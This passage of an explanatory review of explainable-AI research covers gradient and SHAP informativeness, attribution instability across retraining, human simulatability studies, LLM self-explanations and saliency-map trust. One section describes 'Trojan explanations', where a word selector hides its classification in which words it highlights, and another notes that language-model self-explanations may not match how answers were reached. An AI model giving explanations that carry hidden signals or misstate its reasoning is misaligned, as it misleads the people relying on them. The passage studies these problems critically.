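and the specificity is 1. With L = 1, a range of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that one varies together. For ten pixels of a watermark, they estimate about 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. That is practical for one specific question but not for every group of pixels in a photograph.

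### When does an explanation count as informative?

Günther and colleagues don't assume that the user has a particular question. They start with the set of all functions the model might be computing, given what the user already knows. The prediction narrows this set to the functions that match the model's output at the given input. The explanation narrows it further, to those that would also have received the same explanation.

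A good explanation must do more than rule out a few functions the model might compute. A decision tree's output is constant except at its splits, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at one input rules out trees that split exactly there, but tells us nothing else about the tree.

The explanation has to make the remaining set less complex, as measured by Rademacher complexity. To compute it, draw n inputs at random and flip a coin to label each one +1 or −1. Then find the function in the set whose outputs best match these labels, and average its score over many repetitions:

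R(F) = average of [ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here F is the set of functions and σᵢ is the random label of input xᵢ. If F contains a function that closely matches any random labelling, knowing that the model belongs to F reveals very little about the model. If F contains only one function, the complexity is 0, because random labels agree with that function as often as they disagree.

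A simple example is the class of straight lines through the origin with slopes between −1 and 1, tested at the single input x = 1. The best line has slope 1 for the label +1 and slope −1 for the label −1. It scores 1 in both cases, so the complexity is 1. If we learn that the gradient at the origin is 0.5, only one line remains, so the gradient completely determines the model. That line scores 0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, depending on the random label, so the complexity falls to 0.

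Knowing the gradient at one input doesn't lower the complexity of the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. The sampled inputs almost certainly don't include the one being explained, so a small region around it contains none of them. We can change any function inside that region to give it the required gradient, and it will still match random labels at the sampled inputs as well as it did before.

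Two functions with the same value and the same slope at 0 show what can go wrong:

f(x) = 0.5 + x

g(x) = 0.5 + sin(100x)/100

| x | f | g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.510 | 0.508 |
| 0.03 | 0.530 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.495 |
| 0.4 | 0.900 | 0.507 |

If these were the probabilities that two classifiers assign to "wolf", both would have a gradient of 1 at x = 0. Increasing x by 0.4 would move one classifier from even odds to a confident prediction and barely change the other's prediction.

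### What restores the information

Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't help, because the slopes of f and g both stay between −1 and 1. The functions differ in how quickly their slopes change, and the slope of g reverses within a distance of about 0.03. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when both the gradient and its rate of change have known limits.

Call the second limit β. A prediction made by extending the gradient over a distance d is then off by at most

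½ β d²

For f, β is 0 and the prediction is exact. For g, β is 100, so the error at a distance of 0.1 could be as large as 0.5, which is too large to be useful for a probability. If β were 1, the error would be at most 0.005. The theorem holds for any finite β, but its error bound is useful only when β is small, and Günther and colleagues do not say how small it has to be in practice.

Alternatively, the developer can attach a guarantee to the explanation by stating a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. This makes the gradient informative even if the model is very irregular elsewhere, as long as the model's slopes are bounded. The guarantee has to hold at every point within the radius, so testing a few nearby inputs can support it but can't prove it.

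The pattern is similar for the other methods.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP values | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| anchor with some exceptions | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| anchor with no exceptions | | trees of any depth |
| some input with another label | trees of any depth, differentiable functions | trees of limited depth |
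| the nearest input with another label | | trees of any depth, differentiable functions |

The SHAP result is less obvious than the one for gradients, since SHAP uses the model's outputs over much of the input space. But apart from the overall average, SHAP values depend only on inputs that share at least one feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can match any labels at the sampled points using tiny leaves that contain none of those inputs. A tree of limited depth doesn't have enough leaves to do this. Completeness then helps, because the sum of the SHAP values reveals the model's average output.

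The two explanations that work for trees of any depth both establish the label throughout a region. An anchor without exceptions guarantees the same label for every input that satisfies its rule, and the nearest counterfactual guarantees that any input closer to the original has the original's label. These guarantees also make such explanations hard to compute, and practical software usually returns a counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest.

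Günther and colleagues point out that if each explanation is uninformative, any number of them together is also uninformative, so collecting more doesn't get around the negative results. They find it hard to imagine that local explanations in their current form would be suitable under the EU's AI Act, and they cite its Article 86 as an example of a right to an explanation.

A local explanation should support some conclusions about other inputs, even if it is only meant to account for one decision and not to help anyone reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues argue that the methods all examine the model's behaviour at other inputs, so their results ought to reveal something about that behaviour. More simply, "It was a wolf rather than a husky because of the snow" implies that without the snow the label would have been different, so an explanation that supports no conclusions about other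 inputs can't meet the contrast criterion either.

### When retraining changes the explanation

Suppose the wolf classifier has separate features for snow on the left and right of the photograph, and the two are always equal in the training data. One training run might produce a model that uses only the left feature, and another a model that uses only the right. The two models make the same predictions on every training photograph, but a correct attribution gives all the credit to the left feature for the first model and to the right feature for the second.

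Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about three properties of feature rankings, with a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

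No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if some models rely more on the left feature and others on the right. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say the left. If the ranking is also stable, it puts the left first even for a model that relies more on the right, so it isn't faithful to that model.

The proof is very short, and most of the paper is about how often the situation arises. Caraker and colleagues show that it arises when features are strongly correlated and otherwise interchangeable. In 50 gradient-boosted tree models trained on a breast cancer dataset, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons. Correlation alone isn't enough. In data on 32,581 real loans, the three most correlated pairs never swapped, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

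These rankings describe whole models, but explanations of individual decisions can also vary between models. In a simulation with 25 models and five correlated kinds of income, the main reason for rejection differed between models for 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants.

Caraker and colleagues propose DASH as a remedy, which means training about 25 models and averaging their attributions. On synthetic data with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced the rate at which features swapped places from 19% to 4%. The breast cancer pair still swapped 30% of the time with 25 models. The paper reports no swaps with 50, but it had only 50 models to draw from, so this figure probably compares an average with itself. The paper's own formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed.

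Besides requiring more training, averaging loses the ranking of interchangeable features, which come out roughly tied. That is reasonable when asking what models of this kind tend to rely on, but it is a serious loss when explaining why one particular model made one prediction. In the snow example, the average gives half the credit to each side, but covering the snow on the right doesn't change the first model's output. Caraker and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that developers debugging a deployed model report its own attributions with a warning about instability.

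### Stability as a criterion

Whether an explanation should be stable depends on what has changed. Two runs of a method on the same model and input should agree, so the variation between runs of LIME is error. If retraining or a small change to the input sharply changes the model's behaviour, a faithful explanation must change too. An edge detector would be stable in all these cases because it ignores the model.

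It therefore makes more sense to require that an explanation state where it holds than to require that it never change. It should specify which inputs it covers, how closely it matches the model on them, and whether it describes one trained model or an average over many. Users can then test it by drawing new inputs from that range and comparing the model's outputs with what the explanation implies. For the toy classifier, "each extra 0.1 of snow raises wolf's lead over husky by 0.2, whatever the ears and fur" holds for all inputs. For a deep network the range may be tiny, and a user should know that before acting on the explanation.

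### Are trained networks worst cases?

The theorems of Bilodeau and Günther and their colleagues allow the model to be any function in a very large class, including functions like g that nobody would expect training to produce. Defenders of attribution methods can reply that real networks are much better behaved. Neither theorem rules this out, so it needs to be tested experimentally.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images, and took 20 test examples from each dataset. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the direction of the effect on the network's output, or whether the effect was large. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data,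 perhaps because those networks were fairly simple. On images, every method was close to guessing.

This is strong evidence against the reply for SHAP and integrated gradients on tabular data. The image results are harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people read a map by its bright regions. A method could be unreliable for individual pixels but still be right about a patch of snow.

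Retraining can also change how SHAP ranks features. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 neural networks on the breast cancer data, and 87% of feature pairs swapped places in more than a tenth of comparisons. Random error in estimating the SHAP values can't explain much of this, since repeating the estimate for one fixed network produced that much swapping in only 11% of pairs.

However, Günther and colleagues cite work showing that image classifiers can have low curvature and still be accurate. Developers could therefore build networks whose gradients are informative, but this work doesn't show that ordinary training produces such networks, or that their curvature is low enough over the changes users care about.

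To support the reply for a particular network, one would have to measure how fast its gradient changes around real inputs, over distances that matter to the user, then check the gradient's predictions on new inputs within those distances. For SHAP and integrated gradients, one would have to find a kind of network for which the attributions predict the effect of a change much better than chance. People would also have to be able to recognise that kind of network without first testing the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues found that some methods worked on some datasets, but know of no way to predict which will work where without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

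## Do explanations help people predict what a classifier will do?

An explanation can narrow down a model's behaviour but still not help a reader who can't work out what it implies. The seventh criterion, simulatability, therefore has to be tested on people, which researchers do in two ways. In forward simulation, people study explained examples and then predict the model's outputs for new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its output and explanation, then predict the model's output for an altered version of that input.

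### Four controls

Such tests are easy to get wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine four precautions:

- The explained inputs are different from the test inputs. A LIME explanation includes a predicted probability, so anyone looking at it during the test could just read off the answer.
- The baseline is people's accuracy after seeing the same examples without explanations, since people also learn from plain examples.
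- The test includes the model's mistakes as often as its successes. Otherwise someone could score well by guessing the true label, without understanding the model.
- People have to answer every item. Otherwise a rule that covers only a few easy cases gets too high a score.

Thirty-two undergraduates took part in the study, which used two networks. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify whether someone earned over $50,000. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples and predicted the network's output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted again.

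Besides LIME and anchors, the study included a "decision boundary" method, which lists edits that lead to a different label, and a "prototype" network, which classifies an input by its most similar stored case and shows that case as the explanation. A composite method combined all four. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw explanations. The first two columns split the answers by type of data, and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

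| Method | Film reviews | Personal records | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only LIME's 11.3-point change on personal records and the prototype network's 9.5-point change on counterfactual tests are statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons, so neither is secure. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped them in the counterfactual test. They rated the composite among the best, although it had no clear benefit.

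People may need to experiment with a model as well as look at examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let participants edit hotel reviews during training and see how a classifier's prediction ("genuine" or "fake") and its confidence changed. People are only about 60% accurate at spotting fake reviews, so participants had few preconceptions that could interfere. Some participants also saw highlighted words during training. In the test, all participants worked without highlights. They had to guess the classifier's prediction and then edit the review to lower its confidence in that prediction.

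No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. For BERT, a neural language model, highlights from LIME and integrated gradients didn't help people lower its confidence either. A list of cue words from a linear model trained to imitate BERT on all the reviews did help. The list is a global explanation, so this result gives little support to local ones.

### Attribution maps on three tasks

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues pointed out a flaw in Hase and Bansal's design. The same people always saw the plain examples first, so practice could have affected their later answers. Colin and colleagues assigned different people to each condition. They also added a placebo, a map of visually striking areas made without using the classifier, in case any map made people pay more attention.

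They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of 723. Each participant saw five photographs with the network's predictions, predicted its output for seven new ones without maps, and repeated this twice more. There were three tasks:

- a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, modelled on the one that Ribeiro and colleagues had built;
- a network that sorted leaves into two plant families that non-experts can't easily tell apart;
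- a standard ImageNet network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The table shows accuracy relative to people who saw no maps, averaged over the three sessions, so 1 means no benefit.

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
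| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict the network's output on the wolf task. By the last session, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted it correctly 84% of the time, against 63% for people who had seen no maps. This is the best evidence that gradient maps can expose a fault like the network's reliance on snow. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly on the leaf task. No method helped significantly on the fox task.

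Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its score on the deletion test. The two were at best weakly related, and on the tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best deletion scores. The researchers call this alarming for the field. However, each task compared only six methods, and deletion scores depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. The result is a good reason not to predict usefulness from deletion scores, but it doesn't show that making a map more faithful makes it less useful.

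Their explanation for the foxes is that a map highlighting the ears doesn't show which ear shape means "kit fox", a familiar limit of heatmaps. In support, the regions highlighted for the two foxes looked very alike, and across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions were more alike. The idea is plausible, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

Hase and Bansal used small text and tabular networks, and Colin and colleagues used image networks designed in the mid-2010s. Neither study shows how well people can predict what today's much larger models will do.

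### How people read a map

Neither study has a theory of what people conclude from a map, but *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes one. In this theory, people start by expecting the model to decide as they would. They then compare the map with the one they would have drawn for each possible label, and shift their expectation towards the label whose drawing is most similar.

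The theory treats this as an application of Bayes' rule. For a photograph x with map e, the probability that a person thinks the model chose class c is

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x), summed over the possible classes c′

P(c | x) is what the person would have guessed without the map. The other factor measures how well the map fits the class:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp( −λ (1 − sim(e, e_c)) )

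Here e_c is the map people draw for class c, and λ controls how quickly the fit falls as the two maps become less alike. The similarity, sim, is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. With two classes, the formulas reduce to

log-odds of c after the map = log-odds of c before + λ × ( sim(e, e_c) − sim(e, e_c′) )

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the model labelled a picture "toaster" and a 30% chance that it chose "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.8 to their drawing for "quill" and 0.2 to their drawing for "toaster". If λ is 5, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by e³, or about 20, and the probability of "quill" rises to 90%.

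The theory implies that a faithful map highlighting the snow won't change a reader's guess about the wolf classifier's prediction. Most people would outline the animal whether the label was "wolf" or "husky", so the map differs about equally from the outlines they would draw for each label. Participants in the wolf experiment did learn from such maps, but they had seen several alongside the network's predictions. The theory doesn't cover that kind of learning because it treats each photograph separately.

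To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 photographs and asked which of two labels a network had given each one. 41 participants saw no maps, and 46 saw maps made by Bayesian Teaching, which is not one of the gradient methods discussed here. Two other groups drew the regions they thought mattered for each label. The team had registered its hypotheses and analyses in advance.

Without maps, 73% of people's guesses were that the network had chosen the true label, although it had done so for only 30 of the 89 photographs. Maps raised the share of correct guesses by about 14 percentage points on photographs the network got wrong and lowered it by about 3 points on those it got right. On 33 of the photographs, people's guesses were less accurate with the map than without it.

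The theory's predictions for each photograph had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. That analysis was not preregistered, and the figure slightly overstates the theory's success because the formula starts from the guesses of people who saw no map. The preregistered comparisons are a better test of what the map-reading part adds. Removing that part made the predictions significantly worse, as did measuring similarity pixel by pixel or using a curve on which a closer match could count against a class. But the improvements were small. Including the map-reading part reduced the mean squared error by 0.014, on answers that range from 0 to 1.

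### "Because" and "if only"

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested whether counterfactual explanations help people predict a model's decisions. An app judged whether drinkers were over the legal limit for driving, based on their weight, sex, alcohol intake, drinking time and whether they had eaten. One group of participants read counterfactual explanations (with 3 units instead of 5, John would have been under the limit). Another read causal explanations (John was over the limit because he drank 5 units), and a control group read only the decisions. All 127 participants then predicted the app's decisions on new cases without seeing explanations.

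*Beyond Proxy Metrics* reports average accuracies of 63.6% for counterfactual explanations, 61.4% for causal ones and 59.0% for the control (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026). Counterfactual explanations were significantly better than the control but not than causal explanations. Participants still found counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more. A designer who relied on these ratings would have concluded that counterfactual explanations taught people more.

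This isn't a strong test of whether naming a foil helps. The app had only two possible outputs, so anyone who read that John was over the limit "because he drank 5 units" knew the alternative. The result might differ for a classifier that chooses among 200 bird species.

People also learned more easily about features with two values, such as a full or empty stomach, than about continuous ones such as weight. Most software that generates counterfactual explanations ignores this difference. Telling people that their credit rating would have to be good instead of bad may teach them more than telling them it would have to change from 3.4 to 4.6.

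Which kind of explanation people prefer depends on the situation. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) surveyed 17 people about explanations of a smart home's behaviour. Participants preferred causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem. The study did not measure whether the explanations helped them predict what the smart home would do.

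### Models that explain themselves

A language model can generate a written explanation of its answer. The explanation may not match how the model reached that answer, but it might still help people predict what the model will do.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with GPT-4, by then an old model. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with the model's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted first without the model's explanation and then with it.

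The explanations raised accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people, but the evidence is stronger for the large rise in confidence than for the small gain in accuracy.

Participants' comments show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the second question, but not when that question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Explanations sometimes made predictions worse. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this as a sign that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as a case where a persuasive detail led someone away from a correct prediction.

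### Language models in place of people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models predict the classifier's outputs instead. When Hong and Roth did this, explanations appeared far more useful, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker language model and about 15 for a stronger one. But on the questions that people had also answered, the language model agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time, and guessing would give about 50% on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. The large gains are therefore poor evidence of how much explanations help people.

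In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show how a language model can do well in such a test without using the explanation. They gave language models three kinds of explanation of text classifiers: attributions from LIME, rationales written by a small language model, and lists of concepts drawn from inside the classifier. Concepts had the clearest benefit. Attributions also had a significant benefit with the main language model tested, but all the gains were small compared with the variation between experiments.

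This seems to be because the language models could already do the classifier's task. Given only the class names, with no examples or explanations, they reached accuracies above 70% on several datasets. The test contained as many of the classifier's mistakes as successes, so a reader who always gave the true label would score 50%. To reach 70%, a language model must also have matched at least 40% of the mistakes. Balancing the test, as Hase and Bansal did, stops people from scoring well by giving the true label, but a language model that tends to make the same errors as the classifier can still score well.

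The content of the explanations mattered little. For example, for a classifier of professions, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against "dentist". Both methods scored 0.712 on that group of professions.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues made up an explanation that only named the class, for example by giving the concept "surgeon" for "Class 0". It beat every real method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including an explanation like this in every such test, using more examples that the classifier gets wrong, and trying several language models.

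Kenny and colleagues test language models on a less demanding task, ranking types of explanation in the same order as people do. They ran adapted versions of five human studies on 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The rank correlation between the models' order and people's averaged 0.65, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. It ranged from 0.51 for advice on overturning a loan refusal to 0.76 for explanations of film recommendations.

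In Kenny and colleagues' version of the drink-driving study, eight of the 14 models ranked counterfactual explanations first, causal ones second and the control last, matching the order of the human averages. A random order would match one time in six, so this is better than chance. But the human study found no significant difference between counterfactual and causal explanations, so it hadn't established the order that the models matched. Agreement was also less reliable when the differences between people's averages were small, and in one text task the models were already so good that explanations could help little. Kenny and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to human studies. It is most useful for choosing which explanations to test on people.

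### Maps that people trust

A clean map looks more convincing than a speckled one. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) made plain gradient maps for three versions of an image classifier: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training that also blurred its own intermediate feature maps. Sixty-five graduate students with experience in computer vision rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

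The students saw pictures of clothing and photographs from CIFAR-10. The table lists their ratings alongside the CIFAR-10 networks' accuracy and the maps' scores on a ROAD removal test, where a higher score means a more faithful map.

| Training | Accuracy | ROAD score | Enough information | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 90.9% | 0.20 | 2.08 | 2.02 |
| adversarial | 80.5% | 0.23 | 2.99 | 3.08 |
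| adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 0.24 | 3.33 | 3.14 |

Trust rose by a full point while accuracy fell by ten percentage points and faithfulness hardly changed. The clothing figures follow the same pattern. The two adversarially trained networks resist deliberate attacks much better, which is a good reason to trust them in some settings, but the students couldn't have learned that from the maps. Some students praised the third network's maps because they matched the object better. Readers who compare a map with the one they would have drawn will probably like such maps, whether or not the classifier relies on the object. The study didn't test whether anyone could predict what the networks would do, so it doesn't show that the cleaner maps improved understanding.

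### Persuasive and false

These results strengthen the main objection to taking criteria from psychology, that an explanation can meet them all and still be false. If a classifier relied on snow, "It was a wolf rather than a husky because of the broad muzzle" would be false, but it is as short and contrastive as "because of the snow", and more plausible. Including simplicity among the criteria makes this problem worse, since people already tend to overrate simple explanations.

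Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that also requiring faithfulness isn't enough, because people can misread a faithful explanation. They studied text classifiers in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor has no other input.

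But the selector can encode its own classification in its choice of words to highlight, for example by highlighting words near the start of a text for one class and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test for such signals, they trained a separate network to predict a classifier's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for one classifier and 54% for another, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictors used the signal, but nothing in their design prevented it.

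The selector's highlights can also leave out the word that determined the prediction. Suppose a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short. The selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then highlight only "disappointingly", which the predictor also classifies as negative. A reader would be wrong to conclude that the system as a whole ignored "Iran", even though the predictor saw only "disappointingly".

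Jacovi and Goldberg reject plausibility as the remedy. Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right. When the model is wrong, they argue, a plausible justification turns an innocent mistake into something like a lie. They require an explanation to be faithful and also aligned with its readers, meaning that readers interpret it correctly.

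They propose reversing the order of the steps. The classifier first decides from the full text. The selector then picks out some words, and the system checks that the classifier reaches the same decision from those words alone. The check guarantees that the highlighted words are sufficient evidence for the decision, but not that they caused it. For example, if "disappointed" is enough for a negative verdict by itself, it passes the check even if "Iran" determined the verdict on the full review. The highlight is aligned only for readers who understand this distinction.

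Alignment resolves most of the objection. Research on how people explain things can help a designer choose among true statements about the model and predict how readers will understand them, but it doesn't make a false statement acceptable. It can still lead to a poor choice among the true ones, because the cause people usually name isn't always the most useful one to know. Readers may also interpret the same explanation differently, so a designer has to test alignment with the people who will use the explanation.

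For a gradient map, that means asking readers what they think the map shows about the model, then testing the model to see whether they are right. If a reader uses the toy classifier's wolf-logit map to answer "Why wolf rather than husky?", they will wrongly conclude that the fur favored wolf over husky. The map is faithful to the wolf logit but misaligned with that reader's question.
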